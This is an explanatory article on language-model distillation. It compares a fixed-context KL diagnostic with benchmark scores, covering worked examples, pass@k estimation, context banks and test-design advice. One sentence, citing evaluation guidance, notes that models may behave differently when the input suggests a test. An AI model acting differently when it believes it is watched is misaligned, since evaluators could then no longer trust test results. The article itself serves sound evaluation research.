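# Same-Context Loss and Downstream Performance: Checking Training Diagnostics Against What a Trained Model Does

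## What a same-context loss measures and what a deployment claim asserts

A same-context loss is a language model's average prediction error on a fixed set of texts, computed repeatedly during training. Because the texts stay the same, a change in the loss reflects a change in the model. This makes the loss a consistent way to check that training is having an effect, and it takes little compute. Downstream performance is how well the trained model does when it has to produce whole answers, such as solving a mathematics problem, writing a program that runs, or helping a customer. The two can improve together, but the loss can also improve while downstream performance does not. A developer who mistakes a lower loss for better downstream performance may therefore release a model that is closer to its training target but no better at the tasks it was built for.

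### Tokens, contexts and rollouts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its input, called the context, is the prompt plus the part of the response that already exists (the prefix). For each context, the model computes a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33 after the context "So long and thanks for". To generate text, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The complete response this loop produces is called a rollout. Each token becomes part of the context for all later tokens, so one early draw can change the rest of the response.

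Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in many small steps. Along the way, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Checking whether training has worked usually means comparing an earlier checkpoint with a later one.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

The simplest way to score a prediction is to compare it with an existing text. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text's next token. If the text continues with "all", the model above has an error of about 0.82 nats; if it continues with "the", the error is about 1.11 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The average of these errors over many positions is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models.

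A reference text supplies one correct token per context, while a second model supplies a probability for every token. Distillation trains a student model to match the predictions of a teacher model. The cross-entropy of the student against the teacher weights each token's error by the teacher's probability for that token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) splits this cross-entropy into the teacher's own entropy and the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. Because the student cannot affect the teacher's entropy, minimising the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence.

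KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It has two directions. With p_T for the teacher's probabilities, p_S for the student's, and v running over the vocabulary:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Take a vocabulary of three tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The forward KL is

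$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.392 - 0.139 - 0.069 \approx 0.184 \text{ nats.}$$

Individual terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The cross-entropy in the same example is 0.986 nats, of which 0.802 is the teacher's entropy. A student that matched this teacher perfectly would still have a cross-entropy of 0.802.

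"Closer to the teacher" has no definite meaning unless the direction of the KL is specified. In the example, the reverse KL is 0.192 nats, close to the forward value. Now suppose that further training moves the student's probabilities to 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, so that it is closer to the teacher on the most likely token but gives the third almost no probability. The forward KL rises to 0.430 because it weights by the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher still gives the third token a probability of 0.1. The reverse KL falls to 0.178 because it weights by the student's probabilities, so the third token now barely counts.

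### On-policy and off-policy training

A divergence compares two models at a given context but does not specify where the context came from. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) writes the distillation loss as an average over the prefixes that a "rollout policy" visits, where a policy is a model used to generate text. If the teacher writes the responses, training is off-policy. If the current student writes them and the teacher only scores the student's choices token by token, training is on-policy. Human-written reference texts and responses from earlier versions of the student also count as off-policy because the current student did not produce them.

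Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice seldom reaches, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade every move of one's own games. Practitioners often pair on-policy training with reverse KL and off-policy training with forward KL, but Piskorz and colleagues treat the two choices as independent, and any combination works when the full vocabulary is available.

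### Grading complete responses

In a downstream benchmark, the model writes complete responses and a person or program grades them. The usual measure for tasks with a right answer is pass@1, the probability that a single rollout is correct, averaged over the problems. Pass@k generalises this to the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the model misses the problem only if all k attempts fail.

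The now standard way to estimate this number comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who introduced Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. They drew n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the chance that a random selection of k from the n samples contains a correct one. Inserting the observed success rate c/n into the simpler formula looks equivalent but gives an answer that is too low on average. With two correct samples out of ten and k = 5, the simple formula gives 0.67 and the unbiased one 0.78. The requirement that n be at least k is strict: a proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) establishes that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer samples.

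Pass@1 and pass@k can diverge widely. On three of the programming problems that Chen and colleagues printed, a single Codex sample succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Average pass@1 over these three is 0.36, and average pass@10 is 0.63. A model with a 0.36 chance of success on each problem would have the same pass@1 but a pass@10 of nearly 0.99. Researchers use the word coverage for what pass@k captures at larger k, which is how reliably a model gives good responses enough probability to appear within the allowed number of samples. On the full set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure is useful only if the user can recognise the correct sample, which a programmer can do with unit tests but a person asking a medical question usually cannot.

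### The two quantities side by side

With these definitions in place, the contrast fits on two lines. Let B be a context bank, meaning a stored, frozen set of contexts, and let θ stand for the parameters of the checkpoint under test. The same-context loss, here with forward KL against a teacher, is

$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c \in B} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

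Let Q be the benchmark's collection of prompts and g(x, y) the grade for response y to prompt x. The benchmark score is

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g(x,y)\big].$$

A same-context loss and a downstream score both depend on the model's next-token distributions, so they are probably related. A student with zero divergence from its teacher at every context it could ever reach would be a copy of the teacher, mistakes included, and would get the same score under the same sampling settings. There is also some evidence of a looser link when the divergence isn't zero. When Chen and colleagues compared Codex models of different sizes, cross-entropy on held-out code fell smoothly with size, and pass@1 and pass@100 rose smoothly. But those models came from one family, shared a training recipe, and differed greatly in capacity. It is harder to infer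 downstream performance from loss when comparing two checkpoints a few hundred steps apart, or two students trained with different objectives, and the formulas give three reasons for caution.

One difference between L_B and S is the source of the contexts. In L_B the bank fixes them in advance, while in S the model produces them, because every token it draws enters the next context. Training therefore changes S by changing both what the model predicts at a given point and which points it reaches. Building the bank from the student's own writing, as *Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does with student-generated prefixes, reduces this difference but does not remove it, since the later checkpoint no longer writes quite what the earlier one wrote. Song and Zheng similarly point out that when training data consists of an old student's responses, rescoring them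 updates the teacher's guidance but leaves the contexts as stale as before.

L_B also rewards agreement with the teacher at each token, while g rewards a correct or useful result. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small student model received a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, whose answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated it as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, which solves the problem when it works alone, heavily penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable after the preceding arithmetic, so teacher and student agreed almost perfectly at that position even though the answer was wrong. Similarity to a reference text has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than working ones on BLEU, a measure of overlap with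 a reference solution. They instead graded programs by running them against tests, arguing that human developers judge code this way and that matching against a reference cannot account for the many different programs that do the same job.

Finally, L_B averages over token positions, most of which are routine, while S averages over problems, each counted once regardless of the length of its solution. The way the loss is averaged also matters. Piskorz and colleagues divide each response's loss by its length before averaging across responses, whereas pooling all positions in a bank would give long responses more weight. On the benchmark, the choice of k in pass@k can change how models compare. In one of their experiments, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, students trained on-policy with forward and with reverse KL had similar pass@1, but the forward-KL students had clearly higher pass@10.

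### Three levels of claim

People draw conclusions of quite different strengths from these measurements. The weakest is a learning claim, that the model has learned this signal. A drop in same-context loss between two checkpoints, called the fixed-context gain, is direct evidence for it. Wang and colleagues are careful to say that their diagnostic measures local change "rather than answer-level success".

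A benchmark claim is that the later checkpoint scores higher on a particular test. Only running the test can establish this, but the claim can be read narrowly or broadly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

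A deployment claim is that the model will perform or behave better with real users and tasks. In terms of the formula for S, it replaces the benchmark's prompts with whatever people send, and the benchmark's grade with how well the response serves them. In a conversation, the contexts change too, because users respond to what the model has written. Evaluators use the term "external validity" for whether a test result carries over to such conditions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluation bodies, recommends that a test's prompts, style of interaction and difficulty approximate real use as far as practical. It also warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Results from a realistic set of tasks can therefore still fail to carry over to real use.

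An AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, can score well on a benchmark and still be unready for deployment. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined agents' records and found that a localised failure can severely limit an agent's usefulness even while its overall score rises. They also found that an agent may break rules that matter in the real setting, such as a requirement to ask the user for confirmation. Deployers, they observe, naturally take a good score as a sign of readiness.

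Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured. In their example, a system's ability to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. By this standard, a same-context loss is strong evidence about learning on the bank, but it becomes evidence about benchmark scores only once somebody has shown that it predicts them.

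Salaudeen and colleagues call this property predictive validity, and establishing it takes more than one training run. Within a single run, almost every measure tends to improve with time, so a falling loss and a rising score may show little more than that training continued. A better test compares several runs or training methods and checks whether those with larger drops in loss also gain more on the benchmark. A claim about deployment requires a separate comparison of benchmark scores with outcomes in use. Those outcomes are scarce before release, so some developers approximate them by replaying recorded user conversations with a new model.

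## Building a context bank and computing the gain

Computing a fixed-context gain requires a stored set of contexts, a teacher and two checkpoints of the same student. Wang and colleagues designed their version to find out which of a teacher's token-by-token corrections a student absorbs during on-policy distillation. Benchmark scores are too coarse for this because they mix the effect of a correction at one token with sampling noise, changes in the later context, and corrections elsewhere in the response.

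### The procedure

The student first writes responses to a set of prompts, and software stores each prompt with every valid prefix of its response. A 200-token response supplies 200 contexts, starting with the prompt alone, then the prompt plus the first response token, and so on. These contexts form the bank, which then stays fixed.

The teacher and the initial student then read the stored texts without generating anything. A single pass over a response yields a model's next-token distribution at every position, so scoring is much cheaper than writing new responses. At each position the evaluator computes the KL divergence from teacher to student. After training, the trained student reads the same texts and the evaluator repeats the calculation. The gain at position t of response i is

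$$G_{i,t} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T \,\|\, p_{\theta_\tau}\big),$$

where θ₀ stands for the parameters before training, θ_τ for those after τ steps, and all the distributions belong to the same stored context.

In the three-token example above, the teacher's probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the student's were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the forward KL was 0.184 nats. Suppose training moves the student to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence is now

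$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.108 - 0.081 + 0 \approx 0.027 \text{ nats,}$$

and the gain is 0.184 − 0.027 ≈ 0.157 nats. Averaged over the whole bank, the gain equals the drop in same-context loss between the two checkpoints.

A divergence cannot fall below zero, so the gain at a position cannot exceed its initial divergence. Positions where the student already agreed with the teacher can therefore improve very little, but they can still get worse. This probably explains part of why, in one of Wang and colleagues' analyses, the average gain was −0.130 at randomly chosen positions but positive at those with the largest initial disagreement.

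### Why the bank stays frozen

If an evaluator instead sampled new responses from each checkpoint and compared the average divergences, the result would mix learning with a change of contexts. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026), a study from Tencent, measures the two effects separately. The student was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, and the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. Three versions of the student (before training, after 20 steps and after 40) each wrote eight responses to each of 48 mathematics prompts. The researchers sampled 32 positions from each response, giving 12,288 positions per version, and scored every version on all three sets of positions.

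Write E(a, b) for the average divergence of student a on prefixes that student b wrote. The change that an evaluator would see with fresh responses splits into two parts:

$$E(0,0) - E(20,20) = \underbrace{\big[E(0,0) - E(20,0)\big]}_{\text{learning on fixed prefixes}} + \underbrace{\big[E(20,0) - E(20,20)\big]}_{\text{change of prefixes}}.$$

Over the first 20 steps, the total drop was 0.269 nats, of which 0.226 came from learning and 0.043 from the change of prefixes. Measuring on fresh responses would therefore have overstated the learning by about a fifth. Over the next 20 steps, it would have understated the learning. The student improved by 0.096 nats on fixed prefixes, but the total drop was only 0.078 because its newer responses led to contexts where it disagreed with the teacher slightly more.

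Freezing the bank also reduces noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends scoring two models on the same items and analysing the difference on each item, because the difficulty the models share then largely cancels out. If the losses of two checkpoints have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the standard error of their difference to about a third of its unpaired value. Scoring adds no sampling noise, since it uses the full next-token distribution rather than tokens sampled from it.

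### When an update produces a gain

Wang and colleagues use a short piece of calculus, their Proposition 1, to connect the training signal at one token to the loss on the bank. Let L_fix be the bank loss, ℓ_t the training loss at a single position and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, giving how fast a loss rises as that parameter increases. One training step on ℓ_t changes the parameters from θ to θ − η∇ℓ_t, and the resulting drop in bank loss is

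$$G_t = \eta\,\big\langle \nabla L_{\text{fix}}(\theta),\, \nabla \ell_t(\theta)\big\rangle + R_t, \qquad |R_t| \le \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\,\|\nabla \ell_t(\theta)\|^2 .$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two slopes for each parameter and adds up the results. It is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and zero when they are perpendicular. The proof replaces L_fix near θ with its straight-line approximation and substitutes the step into it. R_t is the error of that approximation, and β limits how quickly the slopes of L_fix can change. Halving the learning rate halves the main term but quarters the upper bound on the error.

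The example shows how close the approximation can be. Treat the student's three logits (the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities) as its only parameters. The gradient of the forward KL is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, or (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). For reverse KL, Piskorz and colleagues give the slope for token v as

$$p_S(v)\left[\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} - D_{\text{reverse}}\right],$$

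which here comes to about (−0.301, 0.200, 0.100). The inner product is 0.140. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted drop in forward KL after one reverse-KL step is 0.0140 nats, and recomputing the probabilities gives 0.0138.

A large KL at a position therefore doesn't guarantee that training on it will lower the bank loss. If the gradient of the KL is perpendicular to that of the bank loss, training on the position leaves the bank loss unchanged to first order, and if the two gradients oppose each other, the bank loss rises. The proposition covers one small step of plain gradient descent on one position. Real runs take many steps, combine many positions in each and usually rescale the gradients, so the proposition explains where gains come from but can't be used to predict their size after a full run.

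Its target is also the loss on the bank rather than the correctness of the answer. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) compared gradients in a similar way, but their target was the student's probability of reaching a correct answer. They estimated that probability by having the student complete its responses many times from each branching point. On two question-answering benchmarks, the correlation between teacher–student divergence and the usefulness of the teacher's gradient was positive but below 0.05, so the size of a disagreement was almost no help in predicting whether correcting it would lead the student to the right answer.

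### Choosing the contexts

The source of the prefixes can change which training method appears to work better. *Teaching a Moving Student* compares copies of a 40-step student that were trained for 20 more steps in different ways. One copy kept training on its own fresh responses, while another trained on responses that the untrained student had written. The copy trained on the untrained student's responses gained more on a bank written by the untrained student (0.078 nats against 0.044), but less on a bank written by the 40-step student (0.027 against 0.057). Each copy improved most on the kind of text it had trained on, so an evaluator comparing methods that train on different text should use at least two banks and state who wrote each one.

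A gain on training prompts may partly reflect familiarity with those problems, while a gain on held-out prompts is evidence that the learning carries over to others. Wang and colleagues used held-out mathematics prompts and repeated the test on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. The Tencent researchers kept the 48 training prompts but collected new responses to them. This guards against reusing the exact training text, but familiarity with the problems could still contribute to the gain.

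A bank can contain only some of a response's positions, but the selection affects what its average means. The frozen probe in *SAKI* (2026), another distillation study, has 2,048 positions from 213 prompts. Half are positions where the method's sampling rule had corrected the student's choice, and half are matched positions where it had accepted it. This design is suited to comparing corrected and accepted positions, but the overall average does not describe a typical response, where corrections may not make up half of the tokens.

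### Full vocabulary or top-K

An exact KL divergence needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. For 57,600 positions and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, storing the teacher's probabilities at four bytes each takes about 35 gigabytes. Keeping only the K = 16 most likely tokens at each position takes less than 10 megabytes. Song and Zheng point out that different ways of treating the omitted tokens lead to different comparisons.

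Suppose an evaluator keeps only the first two tokens in the example. The true gain is 0.157 nats. Leaving out the third token's term gives 0.226, and rescaling the two remaining probabilities to sum to one gives 0.134. Pooling the omitted tokens into a single "other" category gives the correct 0.157 here because only one token is missing. When more tokens are omitted, pooling can understate each divergence but never overstate it.

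The same shortcuts distort training. *ResOPD* (2026) shows mathematically that none of the three top-K versions of the reverse-KL loss it examines generally has the same gradient as the full-vocabulary loss. However, exact calculation has become more practical. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that processes the vocabulary in pieces and keeps only running totals for each position, so it never holds the full distributions in memory. Wang and colleagues compute the gain over the full vocabulary where it is available and use top-K versions only for robustness checks.

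### KL direction

Wang and colleagues trained with reverse KL and measured the gain with forward KL, which can reveal a loss of variety that reverse KL hides. As the earlier example showed, a student can lower its reverse KL while nearly dropping one of the teacher's alternatives, and its forward KL then rises. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports such a loss of variety, with 18.5% of a teacher's tokens coming from widely spread distributions, compared with 6.8% for a student distilled on-policy.

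The drawback is that forward KL on student-written prefixes does not add up to a divergence between complete responses. Zhao and colleagues set out the two combinations that do: forward KL summed over teacher-written prefixes, and reverse KL summed over student-written prefixes. On a frozen bank, even reverse KL has this property only for the version of the student that wrote the bank. A fixed-context gain is therefore best read as an average of local changes, whichever KL direction the evaluator picks.

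### Confidence intervals

A bank with tens of thousands of positions contains much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated positions would, because positions in the same response share a topic, a style and often a mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore use a prompt-cluster bootstrap. They draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the positions from each one, and recalculate the result. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, applies the same method to repeated answers to one question.

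In Miller's data from a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, correcting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large. A bank with 192 positions per response would need a similar correction even if the correlation between the gains at two positions in the same response were only 0.05. The corrected intervals account for variation from the choice of prompts, but not for variation from repeating the training with a different seed.

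### Learnable and incompatible disagreement

Wang and colleagues used this diagnostic to test whether some disagreements are easier to learn from than others. They hypothesized that a student can easily shift probability among tokens it already gives a reasonable probability, but has difficulty learning to favor a token whose probability it puts near zero. They measured this with compatibility, C, the total probability the teacher gives to the student's K most likely tokens.

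In this example, a student has four possible next tokens and K is 2, so its plausible tokens are A and B. The table gives the student's probabilities and a teacher's in two cases.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Teacher, compatible case | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Teacher, incompatible case | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The forward KL is almost the same in both cases, 1.09 and 1.08 nats. In the compatible case, the teacher prefers token B, the student's second choice, and compatibility is 0.15 + 0.80 = 0.95. In the incompatible case, the teacher prefers C, which the student gives almost no probability, and compatibility is 0.43 + 0.05 = 0.48.

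To combine size and compatibility, the method first computes a local disagreement D. This is the forward KL over the tokens in either model's top K, with probabilities rescaled to sum to one. It then puts D and C on a scale from 0 to 1 within each batch, with the 5th percentile at 0 and the 95th at 1, and splits the disagreement in two:

$$D^L = \tilde{D}\,\tilde{C} \quad\text{(learnable)}, \qquad D^I = \tilde{D}\,(1-\tilde{C}) \quad\text{(incompatible)}.$$

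If the scaled disagreement is 0.8 in both cases and scaling leaves compatibility unchanged, the compatible case has 0.76 learnable and 0.04 incompatible disagreement, while the incompatible case has 0.38 learnable and 0.42 incompatible disagreement.

The split might matter because of how the reverse-KL gradient works. Its slope for each token includes the student's current probability as a factor, so a token with a tiny probability receives a weak push. The push towards the teacher's favourite token is 0.41 in the compatible case and 0.10 in the incompatible case. Armandpour and colleagues make the same point about several distillation losses: a teacher can strengthen options that already have some probability under the student but can hardly introduce new ones in a single step. Training on sampled tokens, as Wang and colleagues did, has a similar limitation. When the teacher penalises the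 token the student sampled, the update raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the student's own probabilities, as Song and Zheng explain, so the logit of an unlikely token rises very little.

Forward KL lacks this factor, and the corresponding pushes in the example are 0.65 and 0.47. The training loss, as well as the two models, may therefore affect how learnable a disagreement is. A student trained with forward KL might show a smaller difference between the two kinds, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

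### How much the split explains

Wang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the gain at each position from the two kinds of disagreement, controlling for position in the response and for the student's and teacher's entropy (how spread out their predictions are). With K = 16, the standardised coefficient was 0.087 for learnable disagreement and 0.043 for incompatible disagreement, a difference of 0.044 (95% interval 0.041 to 0.047). Results for K = 8 and K = 32 were nearly identical.

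These numbers support a modest version of the hypothesis. Both coefficients are positive, so students also learned from incompatible disagreement, but less. The coefficients are also scaled to the typical variation in each predictor, not to equal amounts of disagreement. Most importantly, splitting the disagreement raised the share of explained variance by less than 0.001, so the split is almost no use for predicting the gain at any particular position. Wang and colleagues put more weight on the coefficients because gains at single tokens are noisy and include extreme values. That is reasonable for a claim about averages, and a rule that selects thousands of positions can benefit from a weak average tendency.

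In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues compared the gains at positions with high and low compatibility, using only positions where the student was confident and the teacher strongly disagreed. *TIP* (2026), which sorts tokens by student entropy and teacher–student divergence, identifies these positions as the ones to use for correcting a student's overconfidence. Wang and colleagues drew each bank's 57,600 token positions from what they count as 300 contexts, apparently whole stored responses. The student was always Qwen3-1.7B.

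| Qwen3 teacher | Prompts | K | Gap in gain (95% interval) | Gap after matching by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Held-out mathematics | 16 | 0.078 (0.060 to 0.095) | 0.016 |
| 4B | GSM8K | 16 | 0.087 (0.066 to 0.109) | 0.037 |
| 8B | Held-out mathematics | 16 | 0.118 (0.094 to 0.144) | 0.042 |
| 14B | Held-out mathematics | 8 | 0.098 (0.080 to 0.117) | 0.071 |
| 14B | Held-out mathematics | 16 | 0.084 (0.069 to 0.098) | 0.058 |
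| 14B | Held-out mathematics | 32 | 0.078 (0.062 to 0.095) | 0.046 |

The gap is positive with every teacher, for both sets of prompts and at every K. With the 14B teacher it also stayed positive under other definitions of compatibility, although it fell to 0.038 when compatibility was measured by how many of their top 16 tokens the two models shared. Matching by prompt shrinks the gap in every row, and by about four fifths in the first. Much of the raw difference in that row apparently comes from some prompts having both higher compatibility and larger gains, rather than from compatibility itself. The matched figures are the better estimate of the effect, but they are reported without intervals. The evidence is also thinner than the size of the banks suggests, since only 3,342 positions in the 14B bank, about 6%, belonged to the group in question.

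All of these results are correlations within trained models. Wang and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by training students on different selections of about 3% of positions, all from the confident, high-disagreement group. Training on positions with high learnable disagreement produced a gain of 0.015 ± 0.010, compared with 0.006 ± 0.003 for high incompatible disagreement and −0.010 ± 0.015 for low learnable disagreement. This order fits the hypothesis, but the margins of error are too wide for the result to be conclusive.

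Wang and colleagues then used learnable disagreement to select tokens and tested the resulting students on six benchmarks. They note that their evidence comes from mathematics-heavy prompts and almost entirely from Qwen models. They advise that the diagnostic "should be paired with downstream evaluation when making deployment claims".

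## Choosing and running the benchmarks that go with the diagnostic

To pair a fixed-context gain with a benchmark, a developer needs to decide what to compare before training, because someone who looks through ten benchmarks afterward will usually find one that rose. The developer also needs to estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce, since a 10-point gain on a 30-question test can vanish on a second run.

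### Stating the claim before training

The plan should name the claim, the benchmark that will test it and the result that would count against it. For a token selector, the claim might be that training on the 10% of tokens it picks gives higher accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, than training on a random 10%.

In *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026) studied a model that writes by refining a whole block of text over several passes. They fixed acceptance criteria, endpoints and stopping rules before each run, and kept checkpoints that failed a criterion in the analysis. One of their training methods raised tool-calling accuracy by 18.31 points over a distilled checkpoint but lowered mathematics accuracy by 2.80 points. Without a plan fixed in advance, a developer could report only the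 tool-calling gain.

The plan also needs a rule for picking the checkpoint. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) picks the checkpoint for every run by its average score over eight attempts at each question of AIME24, the 30-question American Invitational Mathematics Examination of 2024. The checkpoint with the highest score probably got there partly by luck, so that score tends to overstate its ability. The evidence for the claim should therefore come from a different test.

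### Which checkpoints to score

The diagnostic and the benchmarks should use the same saved checkpoints, including the untrained student and a control with the same training budget. Comparing against the untrained student shows whether training helped at all. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the method that gained on tool-calling scored 69.74 in mathematics. To judge that score, a reader needs to know that it was 2.80 points below the distilled checkpoint and 4.12 above the untrained model.

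The control should receive the same prompts, the same number of updates and the same amount of generated text, without the component being tested. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) match their training methods on updates and on generation per step. For a token selector, a good control is random selection of the same share of tokens. Without a control, a gain on both the diagnostic and the benchmark may reflect only longer training, or the student learning to finish its answers in the expected format. The amount of training data can also affect both, and a study of robot policies discussed later corrects for it.

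A control is hard to interpret if it differs in two ways from the run it is compared with. One of Lu and colleagues' variants added a penalty for drifting from the distilled checkpoint. The penalty took so much memory that they had to drop two of the teachers, which removed a small source of training signal. They therefore treat the effect of the penalty as provisional.

### Choosing the tests

A test close to the training data shows whether what the student learned improves its complete answers. A harder test shows whether the improvement extends to problems the student usually fails, and a test outside the training domain shows whether training made the student worse at other tasks. Wang and colleagues used all three kinds. They trained students on mathematics prompts, then tested them on MATH-500, two years of the harder AIME, and benchmarks for science questions, programming and instruction-following.

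Deshmukh and colleagues show why testing only the target skill is not enough. They trained each student only on problems it had failed in all 16 attempts, and separately measured retention, the accuracy on held-out problems from the same benchmark. Retention was 0.916 when the training targets were the student's own answers with minimal corrections, but 0.744 when they were reference solutions written independently of the student, a difference that a test on the hard problems alone could not have shown.

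A benchmark must also be able to separate the models under comparison. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, divided by the group's mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by their mean. The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether a ranking of small models would hold for larger ones, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, while neither quantity alone did. For models with a billion parameters, the ratio was 27.9 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but only 1.2 on GSM8K, where the spread among 25 models was barely larger than the variation between one model's checkpoints.

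Adding questions doesn't always help. Heineman and colleagues found that the 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, predicted model rankings better than the full test. A developer who trims a benchmark this way should choose the subjects using other models, before seeing the results of the comparison.

Heineman and colleagues also recommend replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which is the model's loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length. This raised the ratio on GSM8K from 1.2 to 7.0, and the share of model pairs that kept their order at the larger size from 46% to 77%. But bits per byte is itself a same-context loss. They rank both the small and the large models by the same metric, so the result shows that one loss predicts another. Bits per byte is useful for choosing training data, but a developer who used it as the benchmark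 would be comparing one same-context loss with another.

### Fixing the grader, sampling settings and token limit

A grader that is too loose about what counts as an answer can create an apparent gain. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an apparent improvement of 11.7 points shrank to 0.8 under a stricter grader. Formatting can also distort a comparison, even when the grader works correctly. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied a base model that often failed to finish with a final boxed answer, a fault that later training corrects. With all problems included, 87% of the variation in one run's gains was common to all the runs. This fell to 36% after Duan excluded the problems where more than a quarter of the base model's answers lacked a final result. Apparently, much of what the runs had in common was that they trained the model to finish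 its answers.

Lu and colleagues decide in advance to withhold a result if the token limit cuts off more than 5% of the outputs or if the grader can read fewer than 90% of them. They compare only scores from one test session on one machine, because the same untrained model scored between 65.62 and 67.76 in mathematics on different machines.

The sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens, should match the intended use. Miller advises against setting it to zero to reduce noise, because removing the randomness in sampling can increase the variance between questions. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This triples the variance between questions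 from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated sampling cannot reduce that variance.

### How many questions a test needs

For a test with n independent questions and one answer to each, the standard error of an accuracy p is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 40% on 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/30) ≈ 0.089, or about 9 points, and a 95% interval from 22% to 58%. An accuracy of 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points.

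As on a frozen context bank, scoring two checkpoints on the same items makes their comparison more precise. Let d be the share of questions on which the checkpoints disagree and δ the true difference in accuracy. The difference on a single question is 1, −1 or 0, so its square averages d, and its variance is d − δ². Miller's sample-size formula then becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

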